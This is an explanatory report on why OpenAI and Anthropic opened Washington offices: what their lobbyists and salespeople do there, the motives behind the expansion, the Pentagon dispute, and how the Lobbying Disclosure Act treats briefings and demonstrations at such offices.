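# Why AI companies open offices in Washington, and what the offices do

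## What an AI company's Washington office is and how the first ones opened

An AI company's Washington office is its base for dealing with the United States federal government. Its staff meet members of Congress and agency officials, show them the company's products and try to win government customers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the rival Claude models, announced plans in 2025 for their first permanent offices in the city. Until then, their Washington employees had worked in shared workspaces.

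The two companies are frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single model can write software, draft a letter or summarise a long report, so almost every federal agency and congressional committee has some reason to care about it. Fortune (2025) also counted Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as frontier developers. Few companies can afford to train such models. Field, in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, reported from court filings in March 2026 that Anthropic had spent $10 billion on training and running its models and had earned more than $5 billion in commercial revenue since it was founded.

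### What a developer can want from Washington

A developer may want a law or a rule. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned. The company wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, and evaluations that a model would have to pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026). Only Congress can pass a federal statute, so a company that wants one sends staff to meet with lawmakers and the aides who draft their bills.

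Other decisions need no new law, because the president or an agency already has the power to make them. Early in 2026, for example, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that would bar the company's clients from using its technology in their own work for the department, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it. Anthropic sued, alleging that the administration had illegally blacklisted it for refusing to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Field reported that the company estimated the designation put at least hundreds of millions of dollars of its 2026 revenue at risk. Companies also seek some executive decisions. Anthropic has long argued for export controls on advanced chips, and the executive branch sets most of the details of those controls.

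Finally, a developer may want an agency to sign a contract for its model and have employees start using it. After a few days in Washington in June 2025, Fortune's reporter had the impression that agencies were eager to deploy the companies' models and that the companies were just as ready to sell them.

These aims affect one another. The order against Anthropic was an executive decision, and its immediate effect was on purchases. A law requiring independent testing would probably also affect which models agencies felt able to buy. A company's lobbyists and salespeople also need to see some of the same officials, though the company could in principle give them separate offices.

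### From shared desks to leased floors

OpenAI had people in Washington for a couple of years before it had an office there. Chan Park, who leads the company's operation in the city, told a Washington DC Economic Partnership business lunch in April 2026 that the local team was "just a handful of us" when he joined two and a half or three years earlier, according to the group's newsletter, *Capital Insights* (2026). By July 2025 the team had grown to about 30 people, according to an earlier issue of *Capital Insights* (2025).

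On July 21, 2025, Albergotti (2025) broke the news in *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals* that OpenAI would open a Washington office as both a policy hub and a showroom. At the April luncheon, Park was still saying the move would happen soon, and the team was still working from a WeWork shared workspace. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, dates the opening to May 2026.

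Anthropic's plans became public a little later. In September 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder and then its head of policy, told the news site Axios that the company would double its Washington staff and open an official office in 2026, having outgrown its coworking space. The employees would work on product, policy, and trust and safety, which deals with misuse of a company's services. Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* also described a week of events meant to launch the expansion, with Clark and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, visiting House and Senate leaders and committee heads.

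In March 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it would open its "first office in DC this spring". It also announced that Clark would move to a new research arm, the Anthropic Institute, and that Sarah Heck, who had once worked on the White House National Security Council, would take over public policy. Engadget's *Anthropic is opening an office in DC while battling Pentagon in court* noted that this came a couple of days after the company had sued the government. Clark had described the plan for the office six months before, so it can't have originated as a response to the dispute, though the timing makes it look like one.

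Published figures suggest that Anthropic's policy team grew several times over in a short period from a small base, but the timing is unclear. *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*, published by Axios in March 2026, describes the company as "tripling its policy team" at that time. Field, writing the same week, reported that the team tripled during 2025 and attributed the figure to Anthropic. The two reports may describe the same growth, or a second tripling may have been due to follow the first. The tripling also can't be combined with the doubling that Clark announced in September, because the doubling covered everyone Anthropic employed in Washington, while the tripling covered one team, some of whose members work elsewhere.

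Anthropic and OpenAI kept hiring after the announcements. In August 2026, Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). In September, OpenAI hired three people for state policy, one of whom would oversee the Northeast, another the Southeast, and the third state cyber defence (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*). They belong to the same global affairs team as the company's Washington lobbyists but work with the states. OpenAI has been encouraging large states to adopt similar AI rules, which would then act as a national standard without Congress passing a law.

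### Inside OpenAI's office

OpenAI leased about 14,500 square feet in the Gallup Building at 901 F Street NW, in Penn Quarter, a downtown district between the White House and the Capitol. The space is modest; another Washington lease from the first quarter of 2026, at 2200 Pennsylvania Avenue, was for 60,000 square feet.

Hoodline's *OpenAI Turns Penn Quarter Office Into AI Showroom For Power Brokers* (2026) gives the fullest description of the interior. The site labels the article as AI-assisted, and it relays reporting by the Washington Business Journal, a local trade paper. According to the article, OpenAI has the fifth floor and uses only a small part of it for standing desks. Most of the rest is meeting rooms, flexible event space, and stations where visitors can try the company's tools. The description is second-hand, but it matches what OpenAI told Albergotti it was planning a year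 earlier. It is also consistent with the size of the floor. The 30 people OpenAI employed in Washington in mid-2025 would have had nearly 500 square feet each, and even a team twice that size would leave plenty of room for guests.

Accounts differ on what "The Workshop" is. Albergotti wrote that it was OpenAI's name for the whole office. The Washington DC Economic Partnership described it as a laboratory inside the office where nonprofit leaders, policymakers and educators could test the technology, and Hoodline also described a workshop area within the larger floor. OpenAI now uses the name for the whole office, and one of its job advertisements requires attendance at "our DC office, The Workshop". The Common Dreams article called it a "lobbying office". The division of labour inside the office shows that "workshop" and "lobbying office" are both partly accurate.

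### Lobbyists and salespeople

Albergotti reported that Park and Joe Larson would head the office. Park is OpenAI's head of global affairs for the United States and Canada and a registered lobbyist for the company. OpenAI was hiring Larson from the defence-technology firm Anduril to run its business with government. OpenAI thus put its policy staff and the staff who deal with customers in the same office.

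The policy side is the federal affairs team, the company staff who deal with Congress and the executive branch on law and policy. In a job advertisement, OpenAI offers $252,000 to $280,000 a year plus equity for a *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs* to build relationships with House and Senate lawmakers and their staff, and to support the company in meetings, briefings and hearings. Applicants need at least eight years' experience and credibility with Republicans. Anthropic advertises a similar job, *External Affairs, US Federal*, at $265,000 for someone to work on House Democrats. That person is to run advocacy campaigns, find lawmakers who matter to the company's priorities and "align them" to those priorities. Each job is one seat on a team that has to talk to both parties, so its focus on one party is not a sign that the company is partisan. Axios noted in March that Anthropic's federal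 affairs team included registered lobbyists from each party.

Government sales staff succeed by getting agencies to sign contracts, while federal affairs staff succeed by changing bills or lawmakers' minds. Anthropic's job listing *Head of National Security Sales (DoW/IC)* covers sales to the Department of War, the current administration's name for the Defense Department, and to the intelligence community. The person hired will recruit a sales team, forecast revenue, answer for revenue targets and hold the team to quotas. The job also requires knowledge of federal procurement rules, contracting for classified work, and the security approvals each agency demands before it will run a new product.

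The distinction is less clear in a given meeting than on paper. OpenAI wants its congressional lead to have worked with the Commerce, Judiciary or Appropriations committees, and Appropriations sets the budgets from which agencies buy software. A conversation with an appropriator about the government's use of AI could therefore help either team. OpenAI also seems to want the two teams to work closely together. It advertised for an executive assistant to serve the leaders of both OpenAI for Government, its public-sector business, and Global Affairs, and to "forge connective tissue between the two teams". The assistant will manage calendars that include classified briefings and customer meetings, and must know how to write differently to "a Senator vs. a Customer vs. an Exec".

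Some Washington jobs belong to neither side, so a count of a company's Washington employees is a poor guide to how many people it has lobbying. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) is a post for someone who will decide which weapons-related requests Claude should refuse and help build the systems that detect them. "Policy" in that title means the company's own rules for its product. Anthropic's *Political Programs Lead* (2026) is a post for someone who will run the company's dealings with candidates, including an effort to offer AI policy education to the 2028 presidential field.

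### Newcomers beside the older technology companies

Google, Microsoft and Meta already had established Washington operations before ChatGPT existed. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic "hardly spent time in Washington just years ago". The gap is closing but still wide. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* reported that Meta spent about three times as much as Anthropic on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, although Anthropic had by then passed the chipmaker Nvidia.

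The older companies' lobbyists also cover more subjects. Google and Microsoft were working on trade, taxes, China and export controls in that same quarter, while OpenAI's filings have listed only artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and copyright. A narrower range is roughly what one would expect of companies with one main kind of product, and it is likely to widen as they enter new industries. Part of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying happens outside their own offices, under contracts reported in Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026). Anthropic hired three new outside lobbying firms around the turn of 2026, in the same period that it launched a health-care version of Claude. One of the firms, Avenue Solutions, has mostly health-care clients. OpenAI has used two large law firms, DLA Piper and Akin Gump.

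GovAI (2026), a research institute that studies AI policy, announced in November that it had also opened a permanent Washington office. Its US policy research team had five people, and GovAI hoped to expand it to dozens. Unlike the AI companies, GovAI has no model to sell, so its staff can offer officials research and advice but no product to try.

### What the staff do there

The work of a company office comes down to five activities:

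- Staff brief officials. A briefing is a meeting in which a company explains its technology or its expectations, whether or not it asks for anything. Senior executives often fly in to give them: according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to tell the administration and lawmakers about the company's coming models in late July.
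- They demonstrate products, sometimes before the public can use them, which makes the demonstration a technology preview. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Albergotti that the company's technology was "our best advocate, our best educator, our best lobbyist".
- They train government employees to use the tools. When the company whose product the officials use or may buy gives the instruction, it is vendor training. OpenAI has advertised for a government "enablement lead", whose duties include increasing product adoption.
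- They sell to agencies, and they arrange the conditions under which agencies can buy. In OpenAI's *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC*, the company seeks someone to build and manage secure facilities for work with government partners.
- They recruit people who already know the city. In April 2026 OpenAI hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google, as Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported. Anthropic's in-house lobbyists include a former Democratic counsel and a former senior Republican aide from the congressional judiciary committees, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

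## Why the companies expanded in Washington

OpenAI and Anthropic usually describe their expansion in Washington as a way to inform lawmakers and the public about AI. Many of the same facts are also consistent with the companies wanting to shape rules, win government customers, or protect themselves from officials, rivals and voters who could harm them. A single meeting with a senator could serve all of these aims, so telling them apart requires finding cases where they would lead a company to act differently. For example, a company that mainly wanted to educate officials would brief them even when no bill or contract was pending, while a company that mainly wanted customers would lose interest if the government stopped buying.

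OpenAI had settled on an office by July 2025 and Anthropic by September 2025, so events in 2026 cannot explain those decisions. They may explain why both companies kept growing afterwards.

### Preparing lawmakers for faster change

In September 2025, Clark told Axios that Anthropic was expanding to prepare lawmakers for the ways it expected AI to reshape American industries within a year. Clark said the hardest idea to get across was how fast things would move. Anthropic then had $5 billion in annual recurring revenue, which Clark called "small potatoes" compared with what the next year would bring.

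Clark was right about revenue, at least, so a lawmaker who believed him would have been better prepared. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year by late May 2026. That was more than nine times the rate about eight months earlier.

Congress also seems to have wanted to learn about AI. Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, told Axios in January 2026 that demand for education about AI had "shot through the roof". People on Capitol Hill were asking how AI relates to financial services, or whether AI software for farming is reliable. Albright has an interest in describing the companies' lobbyists as teachers, but a congressional aide might well ask such questions even when not working on a bill.

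Some of the companies' conduct fits the education motive. The briefings that Altman planned for July 2026 were to cover how OpenAI's coming models would affect work, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman to Brief White House on OpenAI Models’ Impact on Work*. The first outside visitors to OpenAI's Workshop on its opening day were local high-school students, and the company had invited older adults and veterans for later that week. These visitors do not write federal law or buy software for agencies. OpenAI said in *Intelligence as a Utility*, the newsletter issue announcing the opening, that it would also hold trainings and talks there for elected officials, regulators and civil servants.

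The student visits are weaker evidence than they look, though. The classes on using AI take place in a showroom for OpenAI's products, and goodwill among local residents helps a company that worries about public opinion. OpenAI also endorsed two bills in the same newsletter issue.

Anthropic's work in Washington during the week it launched its expansion, in September 2025, went even more clearly beyond education. Amodei and Clark had come to press lawmakers and administration officials for export controls and national transparency rules, according to Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI’s economic impact* (2025). FedScoop, which covers government technology, reported that Anthropic was also pitching the government's adoption of AI as a national security priority. Their message on job automation came closest to pure education. They wanted a federal policy, but Amodei put the request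 loosely, saying that elected leaders "need to start thinking about it". Anthropic also didn't need a permanent office to be heard, since Clark had already testified to a House committee that June. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) argued that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI but also had to get safety right.

By 2026 Anthropic's stated reason for expanding had become more urgent. Heck told Axios in March that "the window to get policy right is closing", the same words Anthropic had used a month earlier to explain why it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a political advocacy group that promotes AI safeguards. This is an argument for passing laws soon, which goes beyond helping lawmakers understand the technology.

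David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, thought the warnings were a lobbying tactic. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry's influence leads policy to serve the industry instead of the public. The content of a briefing can't show whether Sacks was right, because a sincere company and a cynical one could give the same warning. But Anthropic kept giving the warning after it had made enemies in the White House, which suggests its staff believe what they say, though they could also expect the resulting rules to suit them.

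### Asking for rules

Congress gave the companies plenty to lobby about. Members introduced 13 AI bills in September 2025 alone, the month of Anthropic's announcement, according to Congressional Digest's *Congress Introduces Legislation on AI Challenges and Opportunities*. Many such bills would only fund research or worker training, so a raw count overstates the pressure on developers. But some would bind the companies directly. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, a think tank's running list of federal bills, includes these:

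- The CLEAR Act would require developers to notify the Register of Copyrights about the copyrighted works in their training data, with penalties of up to $2.5 million a year.
- The CHATBOT Act would require parental controls for children and a parent's consent before a teenager could open a chatbot account.
- The Workforce Transparency Act would set up a voluntary system for developers to tell the Labor Department how people use AI at work.

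If the companies expanded mainly to influence rules, they would probably make specific requests, mostly ones that suit them, wherever officials were writing rules. Both companies have done this, though they have asked for different things.

Anthropic's policy priorities have been fairly stable. It pressed for export controls and transparency in September 2025, and the following March a spokesperson gave Axios a list that included both, along with a "clear" federal framework for regulating AI and protections for electricity customers. On its *Policy* web page, the company says the law should require developers to publish their evaluations of catastrophic risk. It also wants developers of the most capable models to engage independent evaluators and disclose safety incidents. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said access to advanced chips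 and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States.

These requests would also help Anthropic. The company already publishes a good deal about its safety testing, so a duty to publish would be less of a burden for it than for a more secretive rival. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors. The requests could still be good policy, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic is disinterested.

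OpenAI put much more weight on electricity and construction. In an October 2025 letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Lehane (2025) asked the government to set a target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. By Lehane's figures the United States had added 51 gigawatts in 2024 and China 429, so the target would have roughly doubled the American pace. The letter proposed several ways to get there:

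- extending a tax credit for semiconductor manufacturing to cover AI data centres, servers and grid equipment
- offering grants, loans and loan guarantees to manufacturers
- speeding up environmental permits
- creating a national stockpile of copper and other raw materials.

OpenAI was then committed to a $500 billion data-centre programme called Stargate, so a tax credit for data centres could have saved it a great deal of money. When OpenAI hired lobbyists from other technology companies in April 2026, Bloomberg Tax connected the hires to fights over data centres and energy use.

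Anthropic is also building data centres and wants faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear plants and for long-distance power lines. But it says the companies that need the new infrastructure should pay for it, and it has promised to cover the electricity price increases that its data centres cause. OpenAI asked for much more public support, though OpenAI's Lehane added that the company's data centres could cut their demand at peak times to avoid raising costs for other customers.

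OpenAI's position on safety rules has changed more than Anthropic's. In January 2026 Axios contrasted the company's lobbying to avoid broad regulation with Altman's visits a few years earlier, when he had supported it. In May, on the day the Workshop opened, OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act in Congress and Illinois SB 315, a bill that would require independent audits of large frontier developers. It was the first time OpenAI had used its policy newsletter to endorse legislation. In June Altman went to Capitol Hill to promote OpenAI's blueprint for federal oversight, which included mandatory review of models. The day before, President Trump had signed an order asking developers to share new models with the government for 30 days before release.

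When Semafor asked Senator Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, whether Congress could pass a bill in 2026, she answered "It's June," implying that it was late in the year to pass one. With Congress deadlocked, Lehane was already pursuing what he called "reverse federalism", a state-by-state campaign that OpenAI later hired more staff to run. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes it as a backup strategy. Anthropic had done something similar in 2025, when it endorsed California's transparency bill, SB 53. Clark told Axios that the company would have preferred a federal law but had to try the options available to it.

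So both companies turned to the states where rules were being considered, as one would expect if rules were a leading motive. But if a new law was most likely to pass in Sacramento or Springfield, their Washington leases are harder to explain by legislation alone, and they must have wanted something else there as well.

### Winning government customers

On June 16, 2025, five weeks before the news of its office, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government (OpenAI, 2025). The initiative gave one name to the company's existing public-sector work, including projects with the national laboratories, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury. OpenAI offered agencies ChatGPT in secure environments, hands-on support and, for a limited number of national security customers, custom models. The service also included a kind of briefing, as OpenAI promised government customers "insight into what's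 coming next" so that they could plan ahead.

The first new partnership was a pilot with the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, under a contract worth up to $200 million, though the department may spend much less. OpenAI was to identify and prototype administrative uses of AI, such as helping service members and their families get health care, analyzing purchasing data, and defending against cyberattacks. In July the Defense Department announced awards with the same limit to Anthropic, Google and xAI.

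The order of events strongly suggests that OpenAI expanded in Washington partly to win government customers. The company launched a government business, won a Pentagon contract, and then planned an office that would include both its head of government sales and its head of policy. Albergotti reported at the time that OpenAI hoped to use the office to expand its government accounts and shape regulation.

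Government revenue has been small compared with the companies' other income, though. OpenAI was on track to make more than $12 billion in 2025, according to Albergotti. The Defense Department would have supplied less than 2% of that even if it had spent the whole $200 million in one year. The figures for Anthropic are rougher. According to AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, a summary of the company's court filings, Anthropic had expected its public-sector business to reach more than $500 million a year in 2026, and the dispute with the Pentagon cut that to about $350 million. Futurum Group puts Anthropic's total annualized sales at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion the following May. The original public-sector forecast would be about 6% of the first figure and 1% of the second. Futurum Group also cautions that Anthropic's accounting makes its headline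 revenue look larger than that of peers who use a different method, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

A company could still open an office in the hope of earning revenue later. Particle News reported that Anthropic offered agencies a year of Claude for $1, which was plainly not an attempt to earn immediate income. Once an agency's staff have built their work around a product, the agency may keep paying for it at a higher price, and a Pentagon contract can reassure other cautious buyers.

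In February 2026, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company confirmed its Washington office the following month, along with the growth of its policy team. It would have had good reason to postpone the opening if it had wanted the office mainly to serve government customers, so its decision to go ahead rules that out as the main motive. But it may still have wanted to win those customers back. Engadget suggested that Anthropic might have to find a way to be "re-accepted" by the government, and lobbyists would be useful for that. In the second quarter of 2026, the company disclosed lobbying on Defense Department procurement, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

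### Protection from officials, rivals and voters

The government can do a developer far more damage than the loss of its own purchases. Anthropic saw hundreds of millions of dollars at risk in 2026 from Defense Department work alone. Krishna Rao, the company's chief financial officer, estimated in a court filing that the government's actions could cost the whole business "multiple billions of dollars" that year, depending on how many customers took the broadest reading of them (The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). Days earlier, Amodei (2026) had written in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of the company's customers were unaffected. Both statements can be true because Amodei was describing the legal reach of the Pentagon's designation, while Rao was estimating how nervous customers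 might behave. Amodei also had customers to reassure, and Rao was helping to persuade a judge that the harm was serious.

Suppliers were also at risk. Read literally, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's first public wording would have forced a vital chip supplier to cut ties with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). The article also said that venture capitalists used to avoid most startups with deep government ties because they found the politics too volatile.

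In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took models offline while it negotiated. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that the difficulty for investors was that the government could shut the company down. This risk was more pressing because Anthropic had confidentially submitted draft papers for a stock-market listing. OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, did the same, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

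Anthropic's public prospectus followed in October. The company told investors that its positions on AI safety might lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, and Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But several of these risks had already happened in some form, as Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and facing a Federal Trade Commission inquiry.

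The need for protection explains Anthropic's growth in Washington in 2026 better than it explains the company's 2025 plans. Clark described the new office a month before Sacks's attack and about five months before the break with the Pentagon. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. In the second quarter, its lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury as well as members of Congress.

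But hostility can't account for all of that increase. OpenAI, which the Pentagon had not blacklisted, raised its spending from $1 million in the first quarter to $1.2 million in the second. Anthropic's spending grew at a similar rate, from $1.6 million to nearly $2 million. The comparison is imperfect, since the export controls on Anthropic came late in the quarter and the government also delayed OpenAI's latest model.

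Rivals gave both companies a reason to be in Washington much earlier. Lobbying on AI reached a record $130 million in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet spending heavily, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). A developer that stayed away would leave those companies to describe the technology and propose the rules. Money was also going into elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favour safety rules, while the super PAC Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million on candidates who favour lighter regulation (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026)). Anthropic's gift looks more like an attempt to get particular rules than to make friends in Congress, since a company that only wanted friends would probably have given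 to likely winners whatever they thought about AI.

Anthropic was thinking about voters from the start of its expansion. In the interview that announced the office plan, Clark predicted that AI would be a huge issue in the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential race. In June 2026, Senator Gary Peters told Semafor that "the public has turned against AI". *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported a month before the midterms that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress. A company that expects a change in power needs contacts in both parties beforehand, which fits the bipartisan hiring at both offices.

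Several of Anthropic's choices also suggest that avoiding trouble with a Republican White House was not its main goal. It had hired several former Biden staffers, which annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI, according to The Information. The company then planned to hire a Republican but dropped the idea and promoted Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. It told investors in its prospectus that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue.

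### How the two companies differ

The evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic had different mixes of motives. The timing of OpenAI's expansion suggests that it was mainly seeking customers. Its requests on energy and tax show that it also wanted a lot from government for its building programme, and they can be explained without assuming that it wanted to educate anyone. Anthropic probably cared most about influencing rules at the start. Its leaders asked for export controls and transparency in the same week that they launched the expansion, and they kept asking even when this became expensive. They probably also believed that lawmakers were unprepared. In 2026, protecting themselves became more important to both companies, especially Anthropic.

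Their lobbying disclosures for the second quarter of 2026 are consistent with this, though they list only broad subjects and not what the lobbyists asked for. Anthropic reported lobbying on export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, health care and funding for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. OpenAI added privacy to its usual subjects, such as copyright and cloud infrastructure. Axios found that all the major labs were closely following the government's work on safety standards.

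The companies have moved closer together on safety law. Both now support Illinois SB 315, which requires audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that has criticised OpenAI, told Politico that OpenAI's endorsement was a pleasant surprise.

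## What the law counts as lobbying and which briefings fall outside it

Anthropic and OpenAI disclose what they spend on federal lobbying because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires it. The Act makes companies that employ lobbyists register and report every quarter on their spending, the subjects they lobbied on and the parts of government they contacted. It does not limit lobbying. Many meetings at the two companies' Washington offices don't have to be reported, including some in which a company openly argues for a policy.

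The U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page contains the part of the statute most relevant here. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who receive lobbying reports, explain how they read the law in the U.S. House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). Only the U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia can enforce the Act. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, but it includes many worked examples, several of which resemble what happens in an AI company's office.

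### Who counts as a covered official

A communication can count as lobbying under the Act only if it goes to a covered official. Nearly everyone a company would want to meet in Congress is one. Members are covered, and so is anyone who works for a member, a committee or the leadership, including staff who answer the phones.

Congress drew the line much higher in the executive branch. The covered officials there are:

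- the president and vice president
- everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House policy offices
- appointees on the five levels of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for the most senior posts, starting with cabinet secretaries
- military officers of one-star rank and above
- Schedule C employees, who are political appointees in confidential or policy-making jobs.

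Most civil servants are not covered officials. Even members of the Senior Executive Service, who run much of the government from day to day, are covered only if they also hold one of the listed posts. A career manager with a staff of hundreds at the Commerce Department is therefore not a covered official, though a junior analyst in the White House science office is. Army officers are covered from the rank of brigadier general up.

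### What counts as a lobbying contact

A lobbying contact is an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about one of four subjects. A company whose own employees lobby for it is its own client. The subjects are:

- federal legislation, including proposals for it
- a federal rule, executive order, or any other programme, policy or position of the government
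- the running of a federal programme, including the award of a contract, grant or licence
- a nomination that needs Senate confirmation.

A communication can meet this definition without making a request. A company that explains to a senator's aide how a draft audit rule would work in practice has communicated about legislation, even if it never says how it would like the senator to vote. A company therefore can't take a briefing outside the Act just by calling it education. Sales meetings can count too. An employee who pitches a contract to a cabinet secretary has made a lobbying contact, whatever the employee's job title.

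The Act then lists 19 exceptions. Some have nothing to do with AI companies (one is for churches), but others fit their work in Washington closely:

- Testimony to a congressional committee doesn't count, so Clark's appearance before a House committee in June 2025 was not a lobbying contact.
- Nor do speeches, articles and other public material. OpenAI could endorse two bills in its newsletter without making a lobbying contact.
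- A company may answer a notice in the Federal Register that asks the public for comments. Lehane's October 2025 letter about energy went to an office where everyone is a covered official, so whether it was a lobbying contact depends on whether it answered such a notice or fell under another exception.
- Communications that a subpoena or an existing contract compels are exempt, as are communications with an agency about its own investigation. Anthropic's dealings with the Federal Trade Commission over its inquiry would generally qualify.
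- A company may ask for a meeting, or ask where a bill stands, as long as it isn't trying to influence the official by asking.
- A company may give information in writing when a covered official has asked for that specific information.
- The Act also exempts anything a company couldn't report without revealing information that the law protects, which could keep some classified briefings out of the public record.

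A company may still have to report what it spends on an exempt communication, because the Act's spending reports cover "lobbying activities". This wider term includes lobbying contacts and the research, planning and other background work that staff do for use in them. For example, a call to ask about a bill's progress is not a lobbying contact, but it is a lobbying activity if the caller is preparing for a lobbying contact.

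### Who registers and what they report

An employee counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period. In one example from the U.S. House, a lawyer spends 15% of her time for a client on lobbying and talks to officials, while a colleague spends 25% of his time for the same client on lobbying but talks to none. Neither is a lobbyist, so their firm doesn't have to register for that client, however much the client pays.

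Specialists can brief officials often without meeting the 20% test. A safety researcher who spends half a day each week briefing Senate aides on a bill isn't a lobbyist, because that is only 10% of a working week.

A company with at least one lobbyist must register once it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from the client. Both amounts took effect in January 2025, and the U.S. House's *Notices and Announcements* page lists the next adjustment for January 1, 2029. A frontier AI developer passes the threshold quickly. Anthropic advertised a job focused on House Democrats at $265,000 a year, and three months of that salary would be enough.

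A registered company must file a report within 20 days after the end of each quarter. The report lists the general issue areas and specific issues the company lobbied on, including bill numbers, and the chambers of Congress and agencies its lobbyists contacted. It also names the company's own lobbyists and any covered government posts that new lobbyists held in the previous 20 years. The company includes a good-faith estimate of its lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

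The public should be able to identify the specific issue from the lobbying report alone, so a bill number by itself isn't enough. But the company doesn't have to disclose which officials its lobbyists met, when they met, or what the lobbyists asked for. Axios found "acceptable use policy", the central issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, among the topics in the company's report for the first quarter of 2026. Anyone who had followed the news could guess what Anthropic wanted, but a company's aim would be much harder to guess from an entry on a less famous subject.

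The spending estimate includes people the company doesn't have to name as lobbyists. In another of the guidance's examples, the chief executive of a defence contractor flies to Washington to talk to a covered official about renewing a contract. The company has to count the plane ticket, part of the executive's salary and the time of the assistant who wrote the talking points. It doesn't have to name the executive, who spends too little time lobbying to count as a lobbyist. By the same reasoning, if Altman discussed legislation at briefings with lawmakers in July 2026, OpenAI had to count the cost but probably did not have to name him.

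### Four visits to a company office

A registered AI company doesn't have to report each visit to its Washington office individually. A visit is reportable if its cost belongs in the company's quarterly total. If a lobbyist took part in such a visit, the report must also reflect the subject and the chamber or agency.

In the simplest case, a company lobbyist urges a Senate aide to change the audit clause in a bill. This is reportable, even if the aide approached the company first, because the aide is a covered official, the subject is legislation, and none of the exceptions applies. If an engineer had made the same argument as a one-off, the company would still have to count the cost as a lobbying expense. But it wouldn't name the engineer, and it would list the bill only if one of its lobbyists had also worked on it.

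A month later the same aide comes back just to watch a demonstration. An employee shows the model summarising a long report and answers questions about how it works, without mentioning any bill, policy or purchase. This isn't a lobbying contact, because none of the four subjects came up, even though a good demonstration may influence the aide more than an argument would. A single remark about how the bill would affect the product could change that. Whether the cost of the demonstration is reportable is harder to settle, because it depends on what the staff intended at the time, which outsiders have little way of checking. If the staff put it on to prepare the aide for a later meeting about the bill, it was arguably background work for a lobbying contact, which would make its cost reportable.

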